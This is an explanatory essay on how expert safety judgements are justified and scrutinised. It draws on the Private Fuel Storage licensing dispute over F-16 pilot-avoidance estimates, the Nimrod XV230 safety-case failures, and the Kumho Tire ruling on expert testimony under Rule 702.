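Three consultants prepared both estimates. Major General Wayne Jefferson did the probability calculations, Brigadier General James Cole had run the Air Force's safety programme, and Colonel Ronald Fly had flown F-16s through Skull Valley.

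For R1, they obtained 126 Air Force reports on serious F-16 accidents over ten years, covering 121 destroyed aircraft. Each man read the reports separately and asked whether the accident could have happened in Skull Valley conditions, and whether the pilot had enough control and time to steer away from a site. The three then met to resolve their differences. They counted 61 relevant crashes and found that the pilot had kept control in 58 (95%). They claimed only 90%, to be conservative.

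Utah pointed out that pilots had kept control in only 58% of all 121 crashes. It added that engine failures, which usually leave a plane steerable, caused only 36% of serious F-16 accidents according to the manufacturer. But those figures included take-offs, landings and mock combat, and the board agreed that the applicant could leave such accidents out. Utah also disputed individual reports. It said that five of the planes counted as controllable had been out of control and that eleven had been on fire, with four planes in both groups. The board reread the reports and found that the pilots had still had time to steer, including one of the five, who had more than four minutes. It found that the applicant had the better of the evidence, "albeit just barely", and accepted the 90%.

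Lowering 95% to 90% was an adjustment by judgement, like the tank engineer's. But the officers recorded its size and reason, and it made their own client's site look more dangerous. It also allowed for error, since they could have been wrong about three of the 58 crashes and still had 90%. R1 therefore reached the fourth degree of explanation, in which others can check the reasoning and data. It did so only after the board questioned whether the 15 reports the applicant had first offered as examples could prove anything, and the applicant submitted the full set.

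### R2 and its eight reasons

The same three officers set R2 at 95% before they had examined any of the accident reports, and without statistical analysis. They relied on eight factors:

1. A pilot would typically have a minute or more before ejecting.
2. He could try to restart the engine and complete the other emergency steps in that time.
3. He would need only a slight turn to miss the site.
4. The Air Force trains pilots to avoid inhabited or built-up areas.
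5. Pilots from Hill would know where the site was.
6. There is open land around it.
7. The weather and visibility in the valley are usually good.
8. The flight computer keeps an F-16 on a straight course after the pilot has left.

Some of the eight factors had good support. Using the F-16 manual, the officers calculated that a pilot flying at 3,000 feet and 350 knots would have 76 seconds before he sank to 2,000 feet, the recommended minimum height for ejection. They estimated the necessary turn at about 4 degrees. But they did not say how often cloud would hide the site, how often a pilot would run out of time, or how they had turned the factors into 95% rather than 85% or 99%.

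Jefferson agreed at the hearing that time, visibility and training mattered most. Suppose that a pilot avoids the site only if he has time, knows where it is and remembers his training, and that these three conditions are independent. For R2 to be 95%, each condition would have to hold in about 98.3% of emergencies. If each held in 95%, R2 would be about 86%. The officers may have had a different calculation in mind, or none. Since they never gave one, R2 reached only the second degree, where experts list the factors but don't explain how they combined them.

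### What Utah said about visibility, time and training

Utah's main witness was Lieutenant Colonel Hugh Horstman, a former deputy commander of the F-16 operations group at Hill. He testified that the shape of the cockpit, the angle of the aircraft, and scattered cloud or fog can hide the ground ahead. A pilot ejecting at 2,000 feet would also have to judge where the plane would crash, at least three miles away. He would have to see the site, or know his position without seeing it, 95% of the time.

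Utah could dispute the officers' view on time without showing that they had miscalculated the seconds available, because a pilot whose engine fails has strong reasons to spend those seconds trying to restart it. A restart saves an aircraft worth $20 million to $40 million and spares him an ejection that could injure or kill him. A 1996 Air Force safety message warned that crews were still delaying ejection during futile restart attempts and ejecting below the minimum height.

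Horstman also described conversations with Major Tom Smith, who ejected from an F-16 in 1995. Smith told him that he had been thinking about survival and had not had time to consider where the plane would land. The judges had Smith's account only second-hand, through Horstman. The applicant's officers had classified this crash as one in which the pilot had time to avoid a site. Both accounts could be right, since a pilot may have enough time but not use it to look for casks, which is the difference between R1 and R2.

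The F-16 manual tells pilots to direct the aircraft away from populated areas "if time permits". Horstman said that this was the only such instruction in about 10,000 pages of F-16 directives and procedures, that it referred to large areas such as cities, and that the Air Force did not train pilots to avoid a particular building. The board assumed, in the applicant's favour, that pilots would treat the casks like a populated area.

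None of the applicant's three officers had ever ejected, and Jefferson and Cole had never flown an F-16. At the board's suggestion, the parties called two pilots who had ejected from F-16s. Colonel Frank Bernard, Utah's witness, lost his engine on an exercise in 1986 and kept trying to fix the problem until he was 170 feet above the ground. The Air Force made a training film from his cockpit recording. He testified that stress is greatest just before ejection and that a pilot's attention narrows to what he needs to survive. But he said that steering a controllable F-16 away from the site would "not be difficult at all".

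Colonel Michael Cosby, a witness for the applicant, ejected in 1993 after turning 180 degrees to avoid an apartment complex and then manoeuvring around another aircraft on the ground. But he accepted that restarting the engine or other concerns could distract a pilot from avoiding the store. The two men's accounts showed that pilots can steer away and that they can be too preoccupied to do so, but two ejections were too few to show whether pilots succeed 95% or 80% of the time.

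### How the board weighed the estimate

The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board judges accepted all three officers as expert witnesses and did not doubt their sincerity. The estimate was therefore admissible, but the judges found that it lacked weight and was insufficient proof. They reasoned that an expert who claims near certainty about people under extreme stress needs solid proof. They thought that the officers' pride in Air Force pilots had filtered what they saw. More generally, they warned that when nobody can measure a quantity, an honest expert may overlook or undervalue other valid perspectives, and readers cannot check the opinion.

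The judges were also uneasy about the kind of credit the applicant wanted. Nuclear safety cases normally allow for human error, but the applicant wanted to count on people not making errors, with no engineered safeguard behind them. The judges knew of no nuclear licence that rested solely on human reliability in this way.

Parts of the board's reasoning are weaker. It quoted pilot errors from 40 of the accident reports, nearly all from other phases of flight. Those errors show that trained pilots make mistakes, but they can't be used to estimate how often pilots fail to steer away before ejecting. Pilot error is also more common in flights that end in a crash than in ordinary flights. The board also objected that the 15 reports offered as examples were only 12% of the total, far below 95%. But the other reports did not record failures to avoid something, and many did not mention whether the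 pilot had needed to avoid anything.

A better objection to the 15 examples is that they were too few and the applicant had picked them. Even in a random sample, a true success rate of 85% would produce 15 successes in a row about 9% of the time. The applicant's final count was 59 relevant crashes in which the pilot kept control. Records showing that all 59 pilots needed to avoid something and did would have been just enough to show a success rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. But the Air Force had investigated these crashes to find their causes, so the investigators had little reason to record where the pilots had steered.

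The board accepted that pilots would generally try to steer away, but it set no value of its own for R2 and calculated the risk as if none of them would. The applicant offered a British study suggesting that pilots avoid ground sites about half the time, which the board found too crude to use. With R2 at 50%, the board's four factors would have given 2.36 in a million, so that much credit for avoidance would not have changed the result.

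### The staff's support and its sensitivity test

The NRC's staff agreed that R2 was at least 95%, and argued that the applicant could have claimed 100%, because no report described a pilot who had the time and opportunity to avoid a ground site and failed. Utah replied that this showed only an absence of bad news. The staff's agreement also added little independent support, because its two witnesses had no experience as pilots and relied on the same training and accident reports as the applicant.

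The staff also tested how much R2 mattered. It reported that a 20-fold increase in the chance that a pilot in control fails to avoid the site, from 1% to 20%, raised the overall risk by a factor of only 2.5. It concluded that the result was "not highly sensitive" to R2.

The arithmetic is right. At an R2 of 99%, R is 1 − (0.90 × 0.99), or 0.109. At 80%, it is 0.28, which is 2.57 times as large. The increase is fairly small because R includes the 10% of crashes in which the pilot has no control, which R2 does not affect. The board was unimpressed because the same range, expressed as successes, runs only from 99% to 80%.

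Neither description shows whether the range crosses the legal limit. With the staff's values for the other four factors, the risk would rise from 0.14 to 0.36 in a million across the range, staying within the limit. With the board's values, it would rise from 0.47 to 1.20 in a million, exceeding the limit at the upper end. The staff's reassurance depended on inputs that the board rejected, including the staff's decision to ignore half of the flights.

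The staff also argued that the one-in-a-million limit was only an order-of-magnitude guide, so even five in a million could pass. The judges refused to relax the limit and wondered why the flexibility should work in only one direction.

### How high R2 had to be

If the four-factor result is P crashes per million years, the store passes when P × (1 − 0.9 × R2) is less than 1. Solving for R2 shows how reliably pilots would have to avoid the store for it to pass under each party's assumptions.

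| Whose four factors | Result without R (per million per year) | Result with R = 0.145 | R2 needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC staff | 1.29 | 0.19 | 25% |
| Applicant | 2.15 | 0.31 | 59% |
| Board | 4.29 | 0.62 | 85% |
| Utah | 7.72 | 1.12 | 97% |

If we round the board's result to four in a million, the required R2 is 83%. But the limit applied to all aircraft risks combined. The board accepted a risk of about 0.16 in a million from F-16s returning by another route, before any credit for avoidance, and 0.21 in a million from bombs that pilots might drop in an emergency. If we add these and give the returning pilots the same credit for avoidance, R2 has to be about 91%.

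R2 could have been badly wrong without affecting the outcome under the applicant's figures. Under the board's figures, the store was acceptable only if pilots failed to avoid it no more than about 9 times in 100. The officers estimated 5 in 100, but they could not tell those two rates apart using their eight factors.

The board was much less strict about an estimate that mattered less. The applicant estimated that 5% of F-16s use the other return route, after Cole had spoken to a commander at Hill and an air traffic controller. The board acknowledged considerable uncertainty but accepted the resulting risk as small, because every reasonable estimate of it was well below the limit.

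### What the NRC's guidance asks of experts

The NRC's staff had already published a procedure for estimates like R2. Its guidance NUREG-1563 (1996), written for the planned waste repository at Yucca Mountain, recommends formal elicitation when, for example, data are not reasonably obtainable or the uncertainties are large and matter to whether the applicant complies. It sets out nine steps:

1. Define the objectives.
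2. Select the experts.
3. Refine the questions and break them into parts.
4. Give the experts the basic information.
5. Train them in expressing their judgements as probabilities.
6. Elicit the judgements.
7. Give feedback and let the experts revise.
8. Combine the judgements and deal with disagreements.
9. Document the process.

The guidance did not cover storage sites, so the applicant broke no rule by ignoring it, but it is a useful standard for judging the R2 estimate. The officers rightly split R into two parts, but they did not estimate time, visibility and attention separately within R2. They fixed their answer before reading the accident reports, which reverses the order of steps 4 and 6. NUREG-1563 also recommends a diversity of independent opinion, but the three officers had all retired from the same service, worked for the applicant and gave a single collective figure.

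The NRC's other main guidance on expert judgement comes from the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which published its method for studying earthquake hazards in 1997. Under the latest version, NUREG-2213 (2018), experts evaluate all the relevant data, models and methods, including those they disagree with, and then represent the centre, body and range of technically defensible interpretations. Independent reviewers follow the work as it proceeds, and the experts must document it in enough detail for others to reproduce the analysis.

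R2 would fail this test too, because it was a single number with no range. A panel that took Horstman's evidence seriously might have put R2 anywhere from 70% to 97%. With the board's other inputs, that would give a risk between 1.59 and 0.55 in a million. A proper elicitation might not have won the licence, but it would have shown the judges that the experts' uncertainty spanned the limit. Calibration questions, such as how often F-16 pilots eject below 2,000 feet, could also have helped.

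### The rule against bare conclusions

Licensing boards have their own rule about unexplained expert opinions. In 1998, when deciding which of the opponents' objections to hear, an earlier panel in this case held that an expert's conclusion is not enough without a reasoned basis, because the judges cannot then assess the opinion. The commissioners endorsed the rule in 2006, in a case about a uranium enrichment plant.

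The rule is a test for admitting objections to a hearing, and R2 would probably have passed it, since eight factors are more than a bare conclusion. But the reason for the rule still applies, because nothing showed how the factors led to 95%. The judges could assess whether pilots had 76 seconds, but not whether that time, good weather and thorough training justified the figure.

Utah's experts had to meet similar demands. In 2001 the board dismissed Utah's concerns about commercial and private aircraft because the State's expert had offered no concrete scientific analysis. In 2003 the board rejected a claim by another Utah witness, Marvin Resnikoff, that falling bombs would skid into the store as a crashing F-16 might. His only basis for the claim was an undocumented conversation with Horstman.

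### The licence after all

After the 2003 ruling, the applicant could still try to show that a crash would not release radiation. The board held a 16-day hearing on this in 2004, closed to the public because details of how to break a cask could help terrorists. It decided for the applicant by two votes to one on 24 February 2005, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Licensing Board Finds in Favor of Company in PFS Case* (2005) reports. Judge Peter Lam, who dissented, had also sat on the 2003 panel, where he asked how 15 accident reports out of 126 could support a figure of 95%.

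The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum* (2005), the public version of the decision, outlines the majority's argument. Engineering analysis and computer simulations identified a speed and angle of impact at or below which an F-16 would not breach the steel canister inside a cask. Reports of earlier crashes showed that more than 80% of crashes into the site would be less severe than that. The chance of a breach was therefore less than a fifth of the 4.29-in-a-million chance of a crash, or under 0.86 in a million, just below the limit. The speed and angle are secret, so the public has the reasoning without the data, which is the third degree of explanation, while Utah's lawyers could see and challenge everything.

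Because the margin was so small, the majority listed four considerations that it found reassuring but had left out of the calculation. One was that a pilot might steer away before ejecting. The judges still refused the "almost certain" credit that the applicant had wanted, but thought the officers' opinions and the anecdotal evidence could justify a much smaller credit, which they didn't quantify.

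The commissioners voted 3–1 in September 2005 to authorise the licence, with Gregory Jaczko dissenting. The staff issued it in February 2006, but the consortium never built the storage facility.

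## The hazard ratings in the Nimrod safety case

Utah's lawyers had a strong motive to attack the 95% pilot-avoidance estimate, so the judges heard its weaknesses in detail. Nobody gave the same scrutiny to the hazard ratings in the safety case for the Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF). On 2 September 2006, minutes after refuelling in flight, Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded over Helmand Province in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The safety case, finished the year before, had listed this kind of fire as a hazard and rated it "Tolerable".

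The Defence Secretary appointed a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave QC, to examine the wider causes of the crash. The executive summary of his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the crash.

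### A hot duct near the fuel

XV230 was the first Nimrod to enter RAF service, in 1969. The fire started in the No. 7 tank dry bay, a compartment near where the right wing meets the fuselage. Haddon-Cave traced the danger to three design decisions. Around 1969 Hawker Siddeley fitted the cross-feed duct, which carried hot air through the bay. Around 1979 British Aerospace added a second duct for the Supplementary Cooling Pack. Around 1989 it fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in flight, which could cause fuel to overflow.

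In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave put the pipes' temperature at 400 degrees. The crew could not reach the bay, which had no automatic fire suppression. The safety case did not address the lack of fire suppression either.

### From "Open" to "Tolerable"

The Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, when the Nimrod had been flying for more than 30 years. BAE Systems, the successor to the Nimrod's two manufacturers, did the first two phases of its safety case. The ministry's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which managed support for the fleet, was BAE's customer and did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

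BAE's engineers recorded the fire risk from the duct as Hazard H73. When BAE handed over its work in 2004, H73 was "Open", meaning someone still had to deal with it, and "Unclassified", meaning it had no risk category. BAE had left 40% of all hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", with H73 counted in both figures. For many of these hazards, BAE had written little more than a vague recommendation of further work.

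BAE had therefore identified the hazard but had not judged how serious it was. Haddon-Cave found that at the handover meetings BAE staff gave the impression that the work was finished and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified.

The ministry's team then had to "sentence" the outstanding hazards, or assign each one a risk category. It classed H73 as "Tolerable", on what Haddon-Cave calls a "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic basis".

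The team's leader, George Baber, told the inquest that a meeting in August 2004 had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable", according to a BBC report copied in the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. Army Technology reports him as saying that a higher grade would have led to further action. His account does not fully match Haddon-Cave's finding that BAE handed H73 over without a category, but both men agreed that the final rating was too low.

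An explosion in flight is catastrophic however rarely it happens, so the decision depended on the likelihood grade, as it did for the tank engineer.

How fully the rating was explained depends on the reader. The files contained enough for Haddon-Cave to find errors of fact, analysis and categorisation in BAE's work. But the people who signed it off had mostly not read it carefully, so they relied on the rating alone, which is only the first degree of explanation. For H73 they had no rating, because BAE had not supplied one.

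### What each organisation checked

BAE handed over its work and had it signed off "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon", as Haddon-Cave put it in 2017. QinetiQ's job was to check that BAE had categorised the risks properly and included evidence that it had reduced them. QinetiQ sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical meeting, and its representatives asked no intelligent questions. It later signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

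The ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project without enough supervision. It also signed without reading BAE's reports carefully or checking the work in any other way. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft at RAF Kinloss might have noticed what was missing, but none of them took part, and very few knew the safety case existed.

QinetiQ had not read the reports, so it would presumably have signed whether BAE had left 4% or 90% of the hazards open. Its signature therefore added no evidence, like that of the colleague who simply signs under the tank engineer's "low".

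The signatures were even weaker evidence about H73 itself. BAE had given no rating for QinetiQ to confirm, so the ministry team's "Tolerable" was a first judgement. But anyone reading the finished file could have thought three organisations had approved it. The team had also failed to appoint a proper Independent Safety Advisor to audit the case.

The extra signatures may even have done harm. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE's presentation lulled the other two organisations into a false sense of security, and the ministry's team "outsourced its thinking". If each organisation believes that another has checked the details, all three may check less than one would alone.

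Even a simple check would have been useful. Counting the open entries in the hazard log would have shown that the work was unfinished, and looking up H73 would have shown that it had no category. *DesCert* (2022), a report on designing systems for certification, argues that the safety case distracted people from the simple requirement that fuel should not meet a source of ignition outside the engine's combustion chamber.

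In his speech Haddon-Cave recommended an article by Tim Kelly, a safety-case specialist at the University of York, that describes a similar problem. In Kelly's example, the top level of a safety case claims that the company has acceptably mitigated every identified hazard and cites the hazard log, but the situation recorded there is more complicated. An auditor who checks only that the claim has a reference will pass the case. Haddon-Cave complained that military auditors tended to do this, examining the process and not the substance.

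### Thirty years without this accident

Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was evidence of safety, but weaker than it sounds. If fatal fires of this kind occurred at random, an average of once every ten years across the fleet, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 30 years. So the record could rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than that.

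Even that is too generous, because the aircraft had changed. The permanent refuelling equipment dated from about 1989, so by 2004 its record covered only about 15 years. That long without a fire can rule out only fire rates above one every five years. The fleet was also ageing, and the RAF was using it heavily over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

The fleet's fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s were also a warning. In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, the cooling system duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this rupture should have been a "wake up call".

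The ministry had demanded much stronger evidence for an earlier warning than it did for the "Tolerable" rating. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's review, describes a 1998 report in which the Nimrod Airworthiness Review Team warned that falling resources and rising demands threatened safe standards. Notes of a meeting about the report dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". The ministry was right to ask for evidence, but it should have asked the same of people who said the aircraft was safe.

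One crash does not prove that the rating "improbable" was wrong, since improbable accidents sometimes happen. Baber told the inquest that the Nimrod would not have been passed as safe if his team had known in 2004 what it knew later. But Haddon-Cave's criticism does not depend on hindsight, because anyone who read the hazard log in 2004 could have discovered that BAE had not properly assessed H73.

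### The dispute over where the fuel came from

Most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could recover it. According to an official announcement from December 2007, carried by Wired-Gov (2007), the RAF's Board of Inquiry could not establish the cause with certainty. The board thought escaped fuel had most likely reached the hot pipe through a gap between two types of insulation.

Haddon-Cave thought the fuel most likely came from an overflow during refuelling. He considered a leaking fuel coupling the next most likely source, and thought it possible but much less likely that a failure of the hot duct had damaged a coupling. The coroner had reached a different view of the source, which Haddon-Cave said matched neither the realistic probabilities nor the evidence.

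This dispute does little to weaken the criticism of the H73 rating, because in all three of Haddon-Cave's possibilities fuel ignites on the same hot ductwork. It does affect what a good assessment would have needed, because records of leaking couplings could have helped engineers estimate one source of fuel but would have been almost no use for estimating overflows. An engineer who relied on those records might have estimated the leak rate correctly and still underestimated the chance of a fire. Insulating the duct properly would have reduced the danger from either source.

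### How the organisations replied

In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, BAE Systems (2009) accepted "full responsibility" for failings in how it had applied its internal procedures, apologised "unreservedly" and said that it had already applied the lessons. In apologising for these failings, BAE did not admit to the more serious charge of deliberately hiding unfinished work from a customer.

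Bob Ainsworth, then Defence Secretary, apologised in a Ministry of Defence statement for "the mistakes that were made" and accepted that the ministry had failed in its duty in key areas. The ministry also created the post of Defence Chief Airworthiness Engineer.

Haddon-Cave criticised ten individuals, including Baber. He accepted that budget cuts and constant reorganisation partly explained Baber's failures, though they did not excuse them. Baber had told him that he sometimes lacked supervision and felt "abandoned" after the ministry removed a tier of senior oversight.

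The campaigning web page *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings* argues that Haddon-Cave blamed the wrong people. It cites three consecutive 28% cuts to the direct airworthiness budget from 1991, well before the 1998 defence review that he treated as the start of the decline. If the page is right, earlier officials bear some of the responsibility, but the earlier cuts would not explain why QinetiQ signed for reports it had not read.

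### What British rules now ask of engineering judgement

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", because he thought the old name encouraged people to assume safety. He also wanted the ministry to write them itself, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* defines a Risk Case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP levels" (ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable"). The ministry did not adopt the new name.

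Defence Standard 00-56, which sets the ministry's safety requirements for contractors, defines a safety case as "compelling, comprehensible and valid", a definition *DesCert* reproduces. A "Tolerable" rating with no explanation is comprehensible, but it can't be compelling to anyone who doesn't already trust its author.

The Ministry of Defence's *SMP10. Safety Requirements and Contracts* requires a record in the safety case "to justify why the system safety requirements are appropriate". The ministry also wants structured written records of safety decisions because its staff change jobs often. On the Nimrod, such a record would have let a newcomer see why the team had categorised H73 as it did.

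Regulatory Article 1205 covers air system safety cases for military aircraft, and *MASSC Issue 3* is the accompanying manual. The manual has a section on the "Primacy of the Safety Case Argument" and separate guidance on the supporting evidence. It also distinguishes the safety case from the report that summarises it, which matters when senior people see only a presentation.

The defence procedures also provide for independent challenge. The ministry instructs reviewers to try to refute the argument, which they can't do just by signing off. This is more useful than a rule that only requires appointing an auditor, because an auditor who never reads the reports can still satisfy that rule.

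The Office for Nuclear Regulation's 2026 guide calls for judgements to be explained and challenged, and is more explicit about sensitivity analysis, which tests how far a result depends on each assumption. For H73, the obvious test would have been to raise the likelihood by one grade. According to Baber, a higher grade would have led to further action, so the test would have shown the team that the outcome depended on a judgement nobody had examined. But inspectors use the guide to judge a case as a whole, and it does not require them to refuse a case because one reason is missing.

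### What "as low as reasonably practicable" adds

In August 2014 the Defence Secretary's safety policy, quoted by the Ministry of Defence, required health and safety risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". The test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner's death. An employer must take a safety measure unless it can prove that the money, time or trouble involved is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

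A "Tolerable" rating is therefore not enough, because the operator must also explain why it did not reduce the risk further. Suppose that insulating the duct across the whole fleet costs £500,000 and removes the danger, that a fire would kill 14 people, and that the ministry values preventing each death at £2 million. If the chance of a fire over the fleet's remaining life is 1 in 1,000, the expected benefit is £28,000. The cost is about 18 times as high, and the ministry could argue that it is grossly disproportionate. If the chance is 1 in 20, the expected benefit is £1.4 million and the ministry must do the work. Thirty years without a fire is not enough evidence to tell which probability is closer to the truth.

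The law does not require a calculation like this. Miller (2018), in *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong*, says that operators normally show that a risk is ALARP with a well-reasoned argument about its causes, severity and controls. Miller, a safety consultant, abandoned numerical risk models after using them for ten years. One of his objections is that industrial leak data consist mostly of minor seepage, which has different causes from the large releases behind major accidents. He also thinks that risk matrices, the grids that combine likelihood and severity, are too subjective to be of real value.

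The Nimrod case supports Miller's complaint about matrices but not his preference for doing without numbers. "It has flown safely for 30 years" was a verbal argument, and it persuaded people partly because nobody calculated how little it proved. Miller reports that reasoned arguments have been universally successful in his work, but he is a consultant describing his own method. An operator can give both the argument and a rough calculation, so that a reviewer can challenge either.

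*AAPWG Paper 011*, a government paper on ageing aircraft, discusses zonal hazards, which arise when separate systems share a compartment, as the fuel system and hot duct did on the Nimrod. Operators have found it difficult to show that these risks are "Tolerable and ALARP" on old aircraft, because many entered service before engineers routinely analysed aircraft compartment by compartment. Later modifications may also have invalidated whatever analysis existed.

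There is also disagreement over how quickly an operator must act. The coroner recommended grounding the Nimrod fleet until the RAF had made certain repairs. Haddon-Cave replied that the coroner had misunderstood ALARP, which he said allows a reasonable time to reduce a known risk. His critics answer that "time" in the *Edwards* case means a cost of the safety measure, such as lost production, not a grace period. On either reading, someone must first recognise that a risk needs reducing, and once the ministry's team had classed H73 as "Tolerable", it had no reason to set a deadline.

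## The tyre examiner in Kumho Tire and the United States test for expert opinion

In a United States federal court, the side that calls an expert may have to show the judge that the expert's opinion has a sound basis before a jury hears it. Nobody who signed the Nimrod safety case had to show this for its "Tolerable" rating. The leading case on experts who rely on experience, Kumho Tire, concerns an engineer who examined a burst tyre by sight and touch and blamed a defect.

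### Daubert and Joiner

The modern test comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families claimed that a morning-sickness drug had caused their children's birth defects. The lower courts had rejected the families' experts because the scientific community did not generally accept their methods. The Supreme Court replaced general acceptance with a broader test, which required trial judges to make sure that scientific testimony was relevant and reliable. Judges could ask whether anyone had tested the theory, whether it had passed peer review, how often it gave wrong answers, what standards controlled its use and whether the field accepted it.

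The families lost again in 1995, when the case returned to the appeal court. The judges complained that they had seen "only the experts' qualifications, their conclusions and their assurances of reliability". The drafting committee quotes this remark in its notes to Rule 702 in the U.S. Code.

In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed PCBs, chemicals found in the transformers he worked on. His experts relied partly on studies of infant mice injected with massive doses. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts' testimony. It held that a judge may find "simply too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered", and need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's *ipse dixit* (Latin for "he himself said it"). The mouse studies could have been sound, and PCBs could have caused the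 cancer, but the experts had not shown how the studies supported that conclusion.

### Two signs out of four

On 6 July 1993 the right rear tyre of Patrick Carmichael's minivan blew out. The van overturned, killing one passenger and severely injuring others. The survivors sued the tyre's maker and relied heavily on the testimony of Dennis Carlson, who had a master's degree in mechanical engineering and had worked at Michelin for ten years. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999) describes his reasoning in detail.

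The Court took it as agreed that the tread had separated from the body of the tyre and that this had caused the blowout. Carlson thought that such a separation ordinarily has one of two causes, a defect or "overdeflection". Overdeflection happens when someone drives on an underinflated or overloaded tyre, which generates heat that can break the bond between tread and body. He looked for four signs of it:

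1. More tread wear on the tyre's shoulders than along its centre.
2. A groove where the bead, a loop of steel wire at the tyre's inner edge, has pressed too hard against the wheel.
3. Deteriorating sidewalls, for example with discoloured rubber.
4. Marks from the rim flange, the part of the wheel that rests against the side of the tyre.

If he found fewer than two of these signs, and no less common cause, he concluded that the tyre was defective.

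Carlson's method was more explicit than the pilot-avoidance estimate in the Private Fuel Storage case, where the experts listed eight factors but gave no rule for combining them. Carlson had a rule, but he had trouble applying it to this tyre, which showed all four signs to a limited degree. The tread had worn from 11/32 of an inch when new to 3/32 in some places and nothing in others. The tyre also had at least two badly repaired punctures, which can cause the same kind of heat. Carlson testified that none of this was significant. For instance, he said the extra wear was mainly on one shoulder, whereas overdeflection would wear both. The opposing expert's measurements apparently showed extra wear on both shoulders.

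So the answer depended on how strong a sign had to be to count. If every trace counted, the tyre had all four signs and the rule did not indicate a defect, but if only the signs Carlson judged "significant" counted, it had at most one and the rule did indicate a defect. When lawyers asked him how he could tell an overdeflected tyre from one that merely looked overdeflected, he repeatedly cited the "subjectiveness" of his method. His opinion therefore reached only the second degree of explanation, because others could check the four factors and the two-sign rule but not how he had turned faint marks into a count.

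Carlson also said that he would ideally look at many similar tyres to judge an unusual bead groove, but he had not done so. He formed his first conclusions from photographs and did not inspect the tyre until the morning of his first deposition (sworn questioning before trial). In an earlier signed report, he had ruled out overloading and underinflation solely because the rim flange marks were normal, without using the two-sign rule.

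### Why the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion

The trial judge excluded Carlson's testimony after applying the *Daubert* factors. When the Carmichaels objected that this was too rigid, he agreed that other factors could count, looked for some in Carlson's favour and found none. The Carmichaels then lost without a trial. An appeal court reversed the decision because it thought *Daubert* covered only scientific testimony, and Carlson was relying on experience.

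All nine Supreme Court justices rejected that distinction. Rule 702 covers "technical, or other specialized" knowledge as well as scientific knowledge, and judges would struggle to draw a line between science and engineering. The justices said a judge may use whichever *Daubert* factors suit the expert. Eight also upheld Carlson's exclusion, while Justice Stevens wanted the appeal court to review it first.

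Justice Breyer, writing for the Court, accepted that experts can draw conclusions from long experience and that qualified examiners can often identify tyre abuse by sight and touch. He asked more narrowly whether Carlson's method could reliably determine why a worn, punctured tyre with faint signs of abuse had failed. The Court found no indication that other tyre experts used the two-sign rule or normally drew such fine distinctions. Nobody cited an article that validated the method, or argued that Carlson would have reported the same conclusion to Michelin on the same grounds.

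The Court also noted that Carlson could not say whether the tyre had travelled 10,000 miles or 50,000. It doubted that an inspection that could not settle this was precise enough to interpret tiny differences in wear. The mileage question somewhat resembles one of Cooke's test questions, but it is weaker evidence than the Court implied, because estimating mileage and recognising overdeflection are different skills, and an expert who declines to guess shows good calibration. Carlson's failure to compare the tyre with similar ones is a better objection, because it bears directly on whether he could tell a normal groove from an abnormal one.

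The Court held only that the trial judge had acted within his discretion. Another judge might have admitted Carlson's testimony, and an appeal court might have upheld that decision too. Neither ruling would have established whether the tyre was defective. Justice Scalia, joined by two others, added that judges may choose how to test reliability but must test it.

### What Rule 702 now requires

The 2000 amendment wrote the reliability test into Rule 702, and the 2023 amendment tightened the wording. If a judge applied the current rule to Carlson, the Carmichaels would have to show that the answer to each of these questions was more likely than not to be yes:

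1. Is he qualified? Nobody doubted this.
2. Will his knowledge help the jury? Most jurors don't know what a bead groove means, so it probably would.
3. Does his testimony rest on sufficient facts or data? He had photographs and a few hours with the tyre, but few similar tyres for comparison.
4. Does it come from reliable principles and methods? He could not point to anyone else who used the two-sign rule.
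5. Does his opinion reflect a reliable application of those methods to this case? He could not explain how he decided that the signs were too faint to count.

In its 2000 note, the committee requires witnesses who rely mainly on experience to explain how that experience leads to their conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis, and how they have applied it reliably to the facts. For example, a police officer can interpret code words in a drug deal. The officer relies on the principle that dealers regularly use code to hide what they are doing, and the method is to apply long experience of such conversations. The committee also cites a case in which a court admitted a handwriting examiner's testimony after he explained his method in detail. But a judge may not settle for "taking the expert's word for it", and the more subjective and controversial the expert's inquiry, the more likely the judge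 should be to exclude the testimony. Even so, the committee found that excluding expert testimony had been the exception since *Daubert*.

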